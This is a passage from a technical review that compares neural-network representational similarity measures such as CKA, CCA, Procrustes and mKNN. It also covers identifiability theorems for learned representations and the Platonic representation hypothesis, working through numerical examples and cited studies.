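The example shows the failure for CKA. Doubling the second coordinate of the first representation, instead of quadrupling it, turns the rectangle into a square. The square has a CKA of 0.86 with each of the other two representations. If 1 − CKA were a distance, the route through the square would be just under 0.29 long, shorter than the direct distance of 0.53. A clustering algorithm could then group both representations with the square even though those two are far from each other. Using the angle whose cosine is the CKA score solves the problem, since each leg is 31° and the direct angle is 62°. Williams and colleagues fix average CCA in the same way.

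A general way to construct a metric is to choose a group of rotations and reflections, align the two representations as well as the group allows, and measure the remaining distance. If the group contains only reorderings of units, two representations count as the same only when their units match one to one. If it contains all rotations and reflections, the metric is Procrustes distance. Invertible maps don't generally preserve distances, so allowing them requires whitening both representations first. Partial whitening gives a continuous range between Procrustes and CCA. Each of these classes of transformations has a proper metric, so requiring a metric doesn't determine which class to use.

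### From neighbour sets to exact distances

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange measures by how much of a representation they use. They call anything that one can compute from a Gram matrix an observable, such as the set of each input's neighbours. One observable refines another if knowing the first is enough to work out the second. This gives a chain in which each item refines the one before it:

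1. each input's set of k nearest neighbours;
2. each input's ranking of all the others by distance;
3. the order of all distances between inputs;
4. all distances, up to a common scale;
5. all distances exactly.

Spearman RSA uses the third item, while CKA and Procrustes similarity use the fourth. CCA does not fit in this chain because it depends only on which lists of values you can get from weighted sums of the units. The two representations in the four-point example match perfectly on that, although no point has the same nearest neighbour in both.

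The order of all distances determines both the spanning tree and each input's ranking of the others, but neither of these determines the other. Suppose d in the first representation moves from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) in one copy and to (1.9, 1) in another. Every input ranks the other three in the same order in both copies, so mKNN is 1 for every k. But the shortest line between the pair a, c and the pair b, d is a–b in the first copy and c–d in the second, so the trees differ. No input's ranking compares these two lines, because they share no endpoint. Conversely, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same tree as points at 0, 2 and 3, though the middle point's nearest neighbour changes.

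Tree overlap is closely related to mKNN because every minimum spanning tree contains the line from each input to its nearest neighbour. These lines make up at least half of any such tree. For the pairs of vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, they accounted for about 88% of the lines that two trees shared. In practice, tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as mKNN at k = 1, and the four-point pair, with a tree overlap of 0.67 and an mKNN of 0, is unusual.

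An alignment criterion can be defined as an observable combined with a way of scoring disagreement, a tolerance and a protocol, which covers preprocessing, the choice of layers and any correction for chance. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. With a few technical additions, the criteria form a lattice, an ordering in which any two have a weakest criterion stronger than both and a strongest criterion weaker than both. Two studies using different criteria can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models without either being wrong.

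A change can stretch distances unevenly but keep their order. For example, multiplying the second coordinate by 1.5 instead of 4 turns the distances 1, 2 and 2.24 into 1.5, 2 and 2.5. RSA, mKNN and tree overlap all stay at 1, but CKA falls to 0.96. CKA falls much further if we replace all the distances with numbers very close to 1, in the same order as before, so that the inputs are almost equally far apart. It drops to about 0.70 for the four points, and to about 0.04 for 1,000 inputs spread evenly along two directions. Shi and colleagues prove that this kind of change can bring CKA close to zero when the inputs vary along far fewer directions than there are inputs.

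CKA can also be high while mKNN is low, because refinement guarantees matching nearest neighbours only when CKA is exactly 1. Adding a fifth input to the original pair, at (100, 0) in both representations, raises CKA from 0.47 to more than 0.999, because the distant point dominates both Gram matrices. Each of the first four inputs still has a different nearest neighbour in the two representations, so mKNN at k = 1 rises only to 0.2.

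All these observables use straight-line distances. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, object that rolling up a flat sheet changes the straight-line distances between its points but not the distances along its surface. They instead compare how two networks stretch small steps away from each input. At each input, they find the directions that one network stretches most and least relative to the other. The distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller relative stretch to the larger. If two networks were identical except that one stretched one direction by an extra factor of 4 at every input, the distance between them would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The method separated networks trained in the "rich" and "lazy" regimes, which are known to produce different computations, whereas common measures rated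 these networks as highly similar.

### Testing a measure against something else

Researchers can't tell from a measure's formula whether it picks up differences that matter, so they test it on networks for which they have some independent idea of the right answer. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked that a measure respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

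They first compared BERT-family language models that differed only in random seed. Measured by PWCCA, layer seven of one model was further from layer seven of another than from any other layer in its own model, so PWCCA failed on specificity. CKA did much better. To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal directions, starting with the weakest, until the layer was as far from the original as the corresponding layer of a model with a different seed.

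| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out | Accuracy of a sentiment classifier using the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 0% | 80% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the accuracy above chance. This is because directions with small variance hardly affect CKA's formula, even when a classifier depends on them.

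The first test assumes that networks with different seeds are essentially the same, which is doubtful. Ding and colleagues note that changing the seed can change accuracy, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. They therefore ran a larger set of tests to check whether a measure's distances increased with differences in accuracy. Procrustes did consistently well, but on one group of models no measure did significantly better than chance.

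Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022) that one can change a network's CKA scores substantially with little effect on its behaviour. One reason is that CKA is sensitive to outliers, such as the fifth point above.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison so far, benchmarks 24 measures on 14 architectures for images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether scores follow differences in the models' accuracy or predictions. The other four use models built so that they should differ. In one, the training data contained artificial clues to the correct label, and the researchers varied how reliable these clues were. A good measure should rate two models as more similar if they were trained with equally reliable clues.

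No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and a little-used measure of neighbour overlap did best on images. Preprocessing also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes scored 0.49 and 0.86 on a test of whether language models had learned from true or random labels, although the versions differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to unit size. These rankings depend on the assumptions behind the tests. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully control what a model learns, and that two models that behave identically may still work differently inside.

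Wu and colleagues judged measures by how well they separate families of image models that differ in architecture or training method. They scored each measure by dividing the gap between average similarity within families and between families by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91, Procrustes 2.96, linear regression 2.09, PWCCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02. Among measures that fit a map from one representation to the other, separation fell as the allowed maps became more flexible.

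The flexible measures aren't necessarily worse. The families may share the information that a linear map can extract but differ in geometry, and a low separation score would then be correct. Wu and colleagues leave this open. They raised the separation to 12.42 by combining all the measures, but the combined score has no clear invariance class, so it is hard to say what two models with a high score have in common.

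Even a well-chosen similarity measure can be inaccurate when it is computed from too few neurons, and neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Kang and colleagues show that both CKA and CCA are then too low on average, because the principal directions of the sample differ from those of the whole population. A low score between a model and a brain may therefore partly reflect how few neurons were recorded.

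### Whether the choice matters on hard tasks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that for sufficiently hard tasks the choice of measure makes little difference. Suppose affine maps relate the pre-activation values of two ReLU networks at two adjacent layers. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in its network's function where its pre-activation value crosses zero. An invertible map can move a kink but can't remove it, so the kinks in one network must line up with those in the other. The units therefore match one to one, apart from their scales. This holds for units that the task uses, and if a task requires at least m of a layer's d units, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units have a match.

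The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for a layer with far more units than its task needs. Exact linear agreement is also rare in practice, though Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions. More importantly, the theorem does not constrain the scale of each unit. The units of the four-point pair would count as perfectly matched, even though the pair has a CKA of 0.47 and no nearest neighbours in common. The theorem brings measures that match units closer to measures that fit linear maps, but it does not bring either closer to measures based on distances.

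### Similar in which respect

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes similarity depend explicitly on an observer, which predicts one representation from the other using the best map in a limited set. The share of variance explained is calculated in both directions, and the score is the lower of the two values. "Usable information" is the paper's term for what such an observer can extract.

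For the four-point pair, an observer limited to rotations scores −0.8, because predicting X from Y leaves a squared error of 9, while X's total variance is only 5. Allowing uniform rescaling as well raises the score to 0.64, the square of the Procrustes similarity, and allowing all linear maps raises it to 1. Enlarging the set of maps never lowers the score. Almudévar and Ortega compared layers of trained image classifiers and found that scores for rotations with rescaling closely tracked CKA (R² = 0.94) and RSA (R² = 0.91), and tracked SVCCA less closely (R² = 0.65). The comparison covered only simple fully connected networks, and they treat the standard measures as proxies for usable information, not exact estimates of it. They conclude that no measure suits every purpose and that analysts have to choose the set of maps themselves.

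The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar is empty until someone says in which respect, because any two things have countless properties in common. Which respects matter also depends on who is comparing. At an airport, a pilot cares about the weight of the luggage and a passenger about who owns it. Goodman also noted that once the respect is clear, the word "similar" adds little, because one can name the shared property instead.

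Stating a measure's invariance class answers part of this objection. The class specifies which differences the measure ignores and, for a true metric, exactly when two representations count as the same. It doesn't specify how much the remaining differences count, so readers need more than the class to interpret a score. Procrustes similarity and CKA have the same invariance class, but they give the four-point pair scores of 0.8 and 0.47, respectively, because CKA gives more weight to directions with large variance.

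The question should also determine the class of transformations a measure ignores. If the four points come from a ReLU layer, one unit's activations can be multiplied by 4 without changing the function the network computes. CKA and Procrustes similarity are not invariant to this rescaling, so a low score on either is not evidence that two such networks compute different functions. If the question is which inputs a search by distance would return, the rescaling matters a great deal, and CCA's perfect score is misleading.

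## What training data and objective determine about a representation

Before training any network, one can ask which properties of its representations the data and objective will force every well-trained network to share. Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, either exactly or up to a stated class of transformations. A network's weights are not identifiable, because reordering the units changes them without affecting the objective, but its representations may be identifiable up to a simple transformation. The same question arises for sparse dictionaries of features and for the circuits that analysts extract from networks.

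### Runs that agree and are all wrong

Nelson and colleagues state their distinction between statistical and structural identifiability precisely. It concerns optimal runs, meaning those that reach the lowest possible value of the objective, averaged over the whole distribution of the data. Let H be a class of changes, such as the rotations, and let ε be a tolerance. A representation is statistically identifiable up to H if, for any two optimal runs with representations f and f′, some change h in H gives

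‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

A representation is structurally identifiable if every optimal training run matches the true hidden factors to within a given tolerance, up to a change in H, the set of allowed transformations. If the changes in H don't stretch distances too much, two runs that are both close to the true factors are also close to each other. Structural identifiability then implies statistical identifiability, but not the reverse.

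Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with linear regression. Suppose that y = x² plus random noise, that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that everyone fits a straight line by least squares. With unlimited data, everyone finds the line y = x − 1/6. They agree perfectly, but the true relation is a curve, and they have all found the straight line closest to it.

Training runs can agree on a representation that doesn't separate the hidden factors behind the data. Suppose two independent factors s and t, with equal variance and a mean of zero, produce data points (s, s + t). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A linear autoencoder with a single hidden unit minimises the squared error by keeping the direction in which the data vary most. In every optimal run, the unit's activation is therefore a multiple of 1.618s + t, which mixes the two factors.

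### Equal predictions imply linearly related representations

The best-known theorem concerns the last hidden layer of classifiers and language models. Roeder, Metz and Kingma published it in 2021, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a short derivation. The models in question compute the probability of an output y, such as the next word, as

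p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where f(x) is the last layer's representation of the input, g(y) is a learned vector for the output, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Choose a reference output y₀ and subtract its log probability from that of y. Z(x) cancels, which leaves the log-odds of y against y₀:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now suppose that a second network, with vectors f′ and g′ and the same number M of units, gives the same probabilities. Its log-odds must be the same too, so for every x and y

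f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Each output y supplies one such equation. Choose M outputs whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. The same outputs give a matrix L′ for the second network. The M equations together say that Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and since L is invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

A doesn't depend on the input x, so the same matrix relates the two representations for all inputs. A is invertible if the vectors f(x) span the whole space.

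The stretched four-point pair fits this theorem if the first network's three outputs have vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second network's have vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1/4). Input d is at (2, 1) in the first network and at (2, 4) in the second. In both networks, its log-odds for the second and third outputs against the first are 2 and 1. The other three inputs also have the same log-odds in both networks, and A divides the second coordinate by 4. But the nearest neighbour of a is c in one network and b in the other. Perfect training on unlimited data would not determine which neighbour is nearer, because both networks reach the same value of the objective. The data and objective do determine the information that a linear map can extract, which is also what CCA compares.

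### When the outputs leave some directions free

The proof relies on a diversity condition, which requires M linearly independent differences between output vectors, and input vectors that span the space. Here M is the number of units in the model's last layer, and meeting the condition takes at least M + 1 outputs. The language model GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs, each a word piece, and roughly a thousand units in its last layer, so it has more than enough outputs. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 units in that layer cannot meet the condition.

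Without diversity, part of the representation can be arbitrary. Suppose the first network in the four-point example has only two outputs, with vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0). The log-odds for a, b, c and d are then 0, 2, 0 and 2, and the second coordinate has no effect on them. Replacing the second coordinates 0, 0, 1 and 1 with 0, 7, −3 and 1 changes no predictions, but no linear map relates the old and new representations.

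*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that doesn't assume diversity and also covers networks with different numbers of units. It separates the parts of the input and output vectors that contribute to the inner products from the parts that don't. Two networks give the same probabilities exactly when suitable invertible linear maps relate their contributing parts, and the other parts can differ in any way. The contributing parts then have the same number of dimensions in both networks, even if one layer is much wider than the other. This number, which the paper calls effective complexity, therefore depends only on the predictions. It is 1 in the example with two outputs.

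The theorem helps to explain which of the linear patterns in language models must recur. Take a text s and append the question "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if its vector for the text with the question is a fixed linear function of its vector for the text alone, plus a constant:

f(s + question) = B f(s) + b.

If f = A f′ for a second model, substituting gives

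f′(s + question) = A⁻¹BA f′(s) + A⁻¹b,

which has the same form. So if one model has this property, every model with the same predictions has it, and if one lacks it, they all do. When diversity fails, the result still holds as long as the property involves only the contributing parts. It follows that a linear classifier applied to f(s) can predict the model's answer to the question either in all of these models or in none.

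A more famous pattern is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the contributing part, this is equivalent to a statement about probabilities:

log [p(easy|s) / p(easiest|s)] = β log [p(lucky|s) / p(luckiest|s)] for every text s,

with one constant β. Any model with the same probabilities must satisfy this equation too. Outside the contributing part, the differences need not be parallel.

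Researchers nevertheless keep finding parallel differences when they plot the leading principal components of whole vectors. Large free parts would dominate those components and hide the pattern, so they are probably small in trained models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to satisfy diversity, or that training may favour some of the equivalent solutions. Their theorem doesn't show which explanation is right. It also assumes exactly equal predictions over a shared vocabulary, which real models don't achieve, partly because the exponential formula never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, although some strings never occur in real text.

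### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two training runs never end with exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether models with nearly equal predictions also have representations that are nearly linearly related. The usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain far from any linear relation.

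The construction is easiest to picture with two units. The output vectors are the spokes of a wheel, all of length ρ, with one label per spoke. Each input lies closest in angle to the spoke of its own label. The second network has the same spokes, but the labels are assigned to them in a different order. Each input moves with its label, keeping its length and its angle to the spoke. Pictures of cats are still next to the cat spoke, but pictures of dogs, which used to be beside them, may now be on the opposite side. For some reorderings, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

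With short spokes, the two networks' predictions differ noticeably, because each network, given a picture of a cat, assigns some probability to whichever label is on the neighbouring spoke. As the spoke length ρ grows, both networks put almost all the probability on the correct label. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The input representations did not change, and their average CCA never rose above 0.001.

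The divergence shrinks because it weights each label's log-ratio by the label's probability. If one network gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the term for "dog" adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. But the log-odds of "dog" differ by almost 7, and the proof of linear identifiability relies equally on the log-odds of likely and unlikely outputs. As a result, when the data has one correct label per input, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have very different representations.

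Nielsen and colleagues repair the link with a distance that doesn't discount unlikely labels. For each label y, let σ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of its log-odds against y₀ in the first network, and σ′(y) the same for the second. The main term is the largest value, over the labels, of

the standard deviation across inputs of [log p(y|x)/σ(y) − log p′(y|x)/σ′(y)].

The same calculation applies to y₀, and a second term swaps the roles of inputs and labels. Two more terms compare the standard deviations themselves. They have a tiny weight and are included only to make the result a true metric.

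If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The theorem first multiplies the representations by Lᵀ and L′ᵀ, which turns them into lists of log-odds. In the wheel example, the new distance stays at about 1.32 for every ρ, so it does detect the difference. However, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two units and 0.0005 for a thousand.

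None of the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained were close enough for the bound to apply, but they did find something resembling the wheel in two networks with two-unit representations and almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18). One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The average CCA between the two representations was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal. The pair therefore shows only that networks with almost equal losses can have different representations.

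Larger networks may be less prone to this. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on an artificial task and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. The wider networks' predictions were closer to each other by the new distance, and their representations were more similar.

### Inner layers

Between an inner layer and the output there are nonlinear steps, so the argument from log-odds doesn't reach it. Nelson and colleagues instead limit how much those later steps may distort distances. Write the output as u(f(x)), where f(x) is the inner representation and u is the rest of the network. If the objective is squared error, every optimal network computes the same function, namely the average target for each input. For two runs, u(f(x)) = u′(f′(x)). If u′ is reversible, this gives

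f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T first applies u and then reverses u′.

So far T could be almost any map. Now suppose that, for any two nearby representations z and z*,

‖z − z*‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖u(z) − u(z*)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z*‖,

and that the same holds for u′. A map with this property is called bi-Lipschitz, and L measures how far it can stretch or shrink distances. T can then change a distance by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A known theorem says that a map that almost preserves all distances is close to a rigid motion, that is, a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. The two representations are therefore the same up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most

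ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the number of units.

If L = 0, the match is exact. The four-point pair involves a stretch by a factor of 4, which requires an L of at least 1. The theorem excludes such stretches by assuming a limit on L, because ReLU networks allow them.

The bound is very loose. For three units, c is about 18.8. With L = 0.01, ε is 2.7 times Δ, which is uninformative because no two representations in a run are further apart than Δ. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of Δ would require L to be below about 0.000014. The theorem explains why networks that preserve distances should agree, but it can't predict how closely real networks agree. It also requires u to be smooth and reversible, and the representations to fill a region without holes or dents. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition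 on L is hard to test, and argue that common techniques such as weight decay push networks towards it.

Nelson and colleagues extend the theorem to the inner layers of language models by treating the last hidden layer as the output. That layer is itself identifiable only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch distances by any amount, so the argument works only if this map is also close to a rotation.

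A direct test used pairs of autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden units in the middle. Their activation function had an adjustable "leak", which limits how far the decoder can distort distances. Pairs whose decoders distorted distances less had more similar representations after the best rigid alignment. This held even though the reconstructions were imperfect, which the theorem allows.

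They also aligned pairs of larger networks. Each error below is the average distance between matching representations, as a share of the largest distance between any two. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. One of the two pairs combined models of different sizes.

| Pair of networks | Reordering and sign flips | Best rigid fit with rescaling | Best linear fit | ICA, then reordering |
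|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Pythia, 160 million weights) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| Image classifiers (ResNet-18) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent. That seems generous, because linear identifiability predicts an error of 0, and the linear fit had only slightly less error than the rigid one. For the masked autoencoders, where the theory predicts a nearly rigid relation, allowing any linear map cut the error by more than half, so much of the difference between these runs was stretching rather than rotation. All the measurements used the networks' training data.

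The last column shows how much of the remaining freedom one can remove without comparing the networks. Whitening reduces an unknown linear map to an unknown rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) then rotates the whitened representation to make its coordinates as independent as possible. If one rotation is clearly the best, every run should produce the same coordinates, apart from their order and signs. Nelson and colleagues prove that a small mismatch ε between runs stays small after this procedure, as long as ICA converges well.

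ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement that the best rigid fit made over reordering alone. It did best on a pair of masked autoencoders and worst on the language models. It therefore removes a useful part of the arbitrariness but doesn't make individual coordinates interchangeable between runs.

### Why hidden factors need assumptions

Even if ICA gave the same coordinates in every run, they might not be the factors that produced the data. In general, no method can guarantee from the data alone that its coordinates match those factors.

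Suppose two independent factors each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If their values are plotted as points in the plane, the density of the points depends only on distance from the origin. Rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance, such as 90 degrees at distance 1 and 180 degrees at distance 2, preserves this density because it moves points around circles without squeezing them together. The new coordinates are therefore also independent and have the same distribution as the old ones.

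But the new coordinates are not the original factors. The swirl moves the point (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (2, 0) to (−2, 0). A process that generates images from the original factors could instead start from the new coordinates and undo the swirl first. Both descriptions give the same images with the same probabilities, so we cannot tell them apart with any amount of data. The same is true of other continuous distributions, since one can convert each factor to a normal distribution, apply the swirl and convert back.

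Nonlinear ICA is the problem of recovering independent factors, without labels, from data that mixes them nonlinearly. Locatello and colleagues drew attention to it in 2019 by showing that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Later work has looked for assumptions that suffice, such as the availability of side information about each input.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the process that turns factors into data almost preserves distances. If the factors are also independent and not normally distributed, and the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly, then whitening and ICA nearly recover the factors, up to order and sign. Almost preserving distances rules out strong swirls, which rotate points by different angles depending on their distance from the origin and so move nearby points apart. The factors can't be normally distributed because even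 an ordinary rotation of independent normal factors can't be detected from the data.

The first assumption is realistic for some simple images. When a white square slides across a black background, a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, a step changes more pixels when the square is large. The distortion is then bounded only if the range of sizes is limited.

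On four standard image sets with known factors, adding ICA to a plain autoencoder raised the average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. This score measures how far each learned coordinate encodes only one factor. On the one set of real photographs, which show a robot, ICA scored 0.44 and a specialised method scored 0.51. The experimenters also used the known factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case results.

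A test on microscope images of cells is closer to practice but less direct, because nobody knows the true factors. A classifier had to tell whether a gene had been disrupted, using plates of cells not used in training. ICA outperformed whitening alone for all six genes. For MTOR, it raised the score from 0.690 to 0.705, where 0.5 is chance, while a random rotation lowered it to 0.679. The classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so its performance could depend on the choice of axes.

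### How training selects among equivalent solutions

Linear identifiability does not determine the matrix A, but every training run ends with particular coordinates. Shi and colleagues work out what determines those coordinates in a linear autoencoder, which reconstructs an input x as WEx. E maps the input to the hidden representation, and W maps the hidden representation back to the input space, so W can cancel any invertible linear change to the hidden coordinates.

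Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW stays constant throughout training. In the simplest case, the input is a single number and the network multiplies it by e and then by w, so reconstruction is perfect whenever ew = 1. When both weights start positive, training ends at e = w = 1 if e² − w² starts at 0, and at e = 2 and w = 1/2 if it starts at 3.75. More data can't make the two runs end at the same weights, since both already reconstruct every input perfectly.

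The two runs differ only in scale when there is one unit, but with several units the starting weights can stretch some directions more than others, as in the four-point pair. Shi and colleagues prove that two gradient-flow runs from independent random starts almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much training data they use.

Weight decay changes this by adding a penalty on the squares of the weights. In the simple case, the penalty is proportional to 2 for the first solution and 4.25 for the second, so it favours the balanced one. In general, solutions can then differ only by rotations and reflections, so all distances agree between runs on the same data. Requiring W to be the transpose of E has the same effect. Under all of these procedures, weighted sums of the hidden units can produce the same lists of values, so the linear information is the same even when the distances differ.

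Experiments with linear autoencoders closely matched the theorem. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the chosen standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably at 4,096 or more examples.

The results were more mixed in networks that Shi and colleagues trained to classify small images, with a linear layer before the output. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbours. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, contrary to the prediction. The imbalance in the starting weights persisted under gradient flow and added to the disagreement in distances, as predicted, but ordinary training with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, created an imbalance with an effect about five times as large. Starting from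 small or balanced weights was also predicted to make distances agree reliably under gradient flow, but it did so in only one of four conditions. The evidence for weight decay therefore carries over to these networks much better than the evidence for initialisation.

The second theorem concerns the objective. Contrastive learning trains a network to give pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph, more similar representations than unrelated inputs. Shi and colleagues compare two common versions, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a simplified setting with finitely many inputs, each of which can be given any representation.

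With InfoNCE, the inner product of two representations comes to reflect the logarithm of how much more often the inputs occur as a pair than chance would predict. With the spectral loss, it reflects that ratio itself. Both objectives therefore learn the same relation on different scales. If D is the squared distance between two inputs under InfoNCE, then the squared distance under the spectral loss is

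2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))),

where t is a constant of the data called the temperature. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The larger distance is still larger, but it is no longer twice as large.

The formula preserves the order of all distances, so every measure that depends only on that order gives the same result for both networks. Their CKA, however, stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

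The predictions held in the simplified setting, but pairs of networks needed a lot of data to produce exactly the same order of distances among eight inputs. None of the 96 pairs matched at up to 268 million examples, and 94 matched at 17 billion. The sizes of the distances still differed by the predicted amount at a trillion examples.

The theorem's prediction did not hold in trained image networks. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs trained with different objectives differed even in which inputs were neighbours. The best order-preserving formula Shi and colleagues found for converting one network's distances into the other's removed a median of 15% of the mismatch that remained after a straight-line fit, whereas the theorem implies 100%. Among 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models, which also differ in their data and architecture, such a formula explained only about 0.1% of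 the total mismatch beyond a straight-line fit. These models therefore differ mostly in which inputs are closer together, not in how distances are scaled.

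## Agreement between independently trained networks

The identifiability theorems mostly compare networks that learned from the same data. Vision models and language models take different kinds of input, yet their representations agree more than would be expected by chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that this agreement grows as models improve and that their representations are converging toward a common endpoint. Later studies reproduced much of the paper's evidence, but researchers disagree about what it means.

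### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. The images and texts used in training correspond to those shadows.

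Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could solve, then measured mKNN within each group. The more capable models agreed more with each other than the weaker ones did.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions. mKNN measures the fraction of a picture's ten nearest pictures whose captions are also among the ten nearest to its own caption. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

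They suggested three causes. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones. All three would make agreement increase with scale, so we can't tell from that trend alone which of them are responsible.

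### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that their layers are wider. Suppose two layers have d units each, and every activation is an independent random number with variance 1. In a finite sample, the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is rarely exactly zero. There are d² of these covariances, and CKA sums their squares, so the errors can't cancel. The expected sum is d²/(n − 1) for n inputs.

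After CKA's normalisation, the chance score for two unrelated layers with d units each, compared on n inputs, is of order d/n. For normally distributed activations it is close to d/(n + d). On 1,024 inputs, two such layers would therefore have a CKA of about 0.5 with 1,024 units each and about 0.8 with 4,096 units each.

In trained networks, units are correlated, so the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi and colleagues use an exact formula for the average CKA over all random re-pairings of the inputs:

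√(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1).

P, a layer's effective number of dimensions, is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. P is about 1.47 for both representations in the four-point example, so the average CKA under random pairing is 1.47/3 = 0.49. The pair's actual CKA is slightly lower, at 0.47.

The chance level of mKNN does not depend on width. If two lists of k neighbours from a set of n inputs are unrelated, each neighbour in one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the other, so the expected fraction of shared neighbours is also k/(n − 1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01.

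Depth also raises scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs even when all the scores are due to chance. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated random layers, the maximum CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

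### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the whole procedure gives when the inputs don't correspond:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, s.
2. Randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, using the same reassignment for every layer, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat the second step many times, for example 200.
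4. Sort all 201 maxima, including s, and take the 191st as the threshold c. This corresponds to a 5% significance level.
5. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is not above c.

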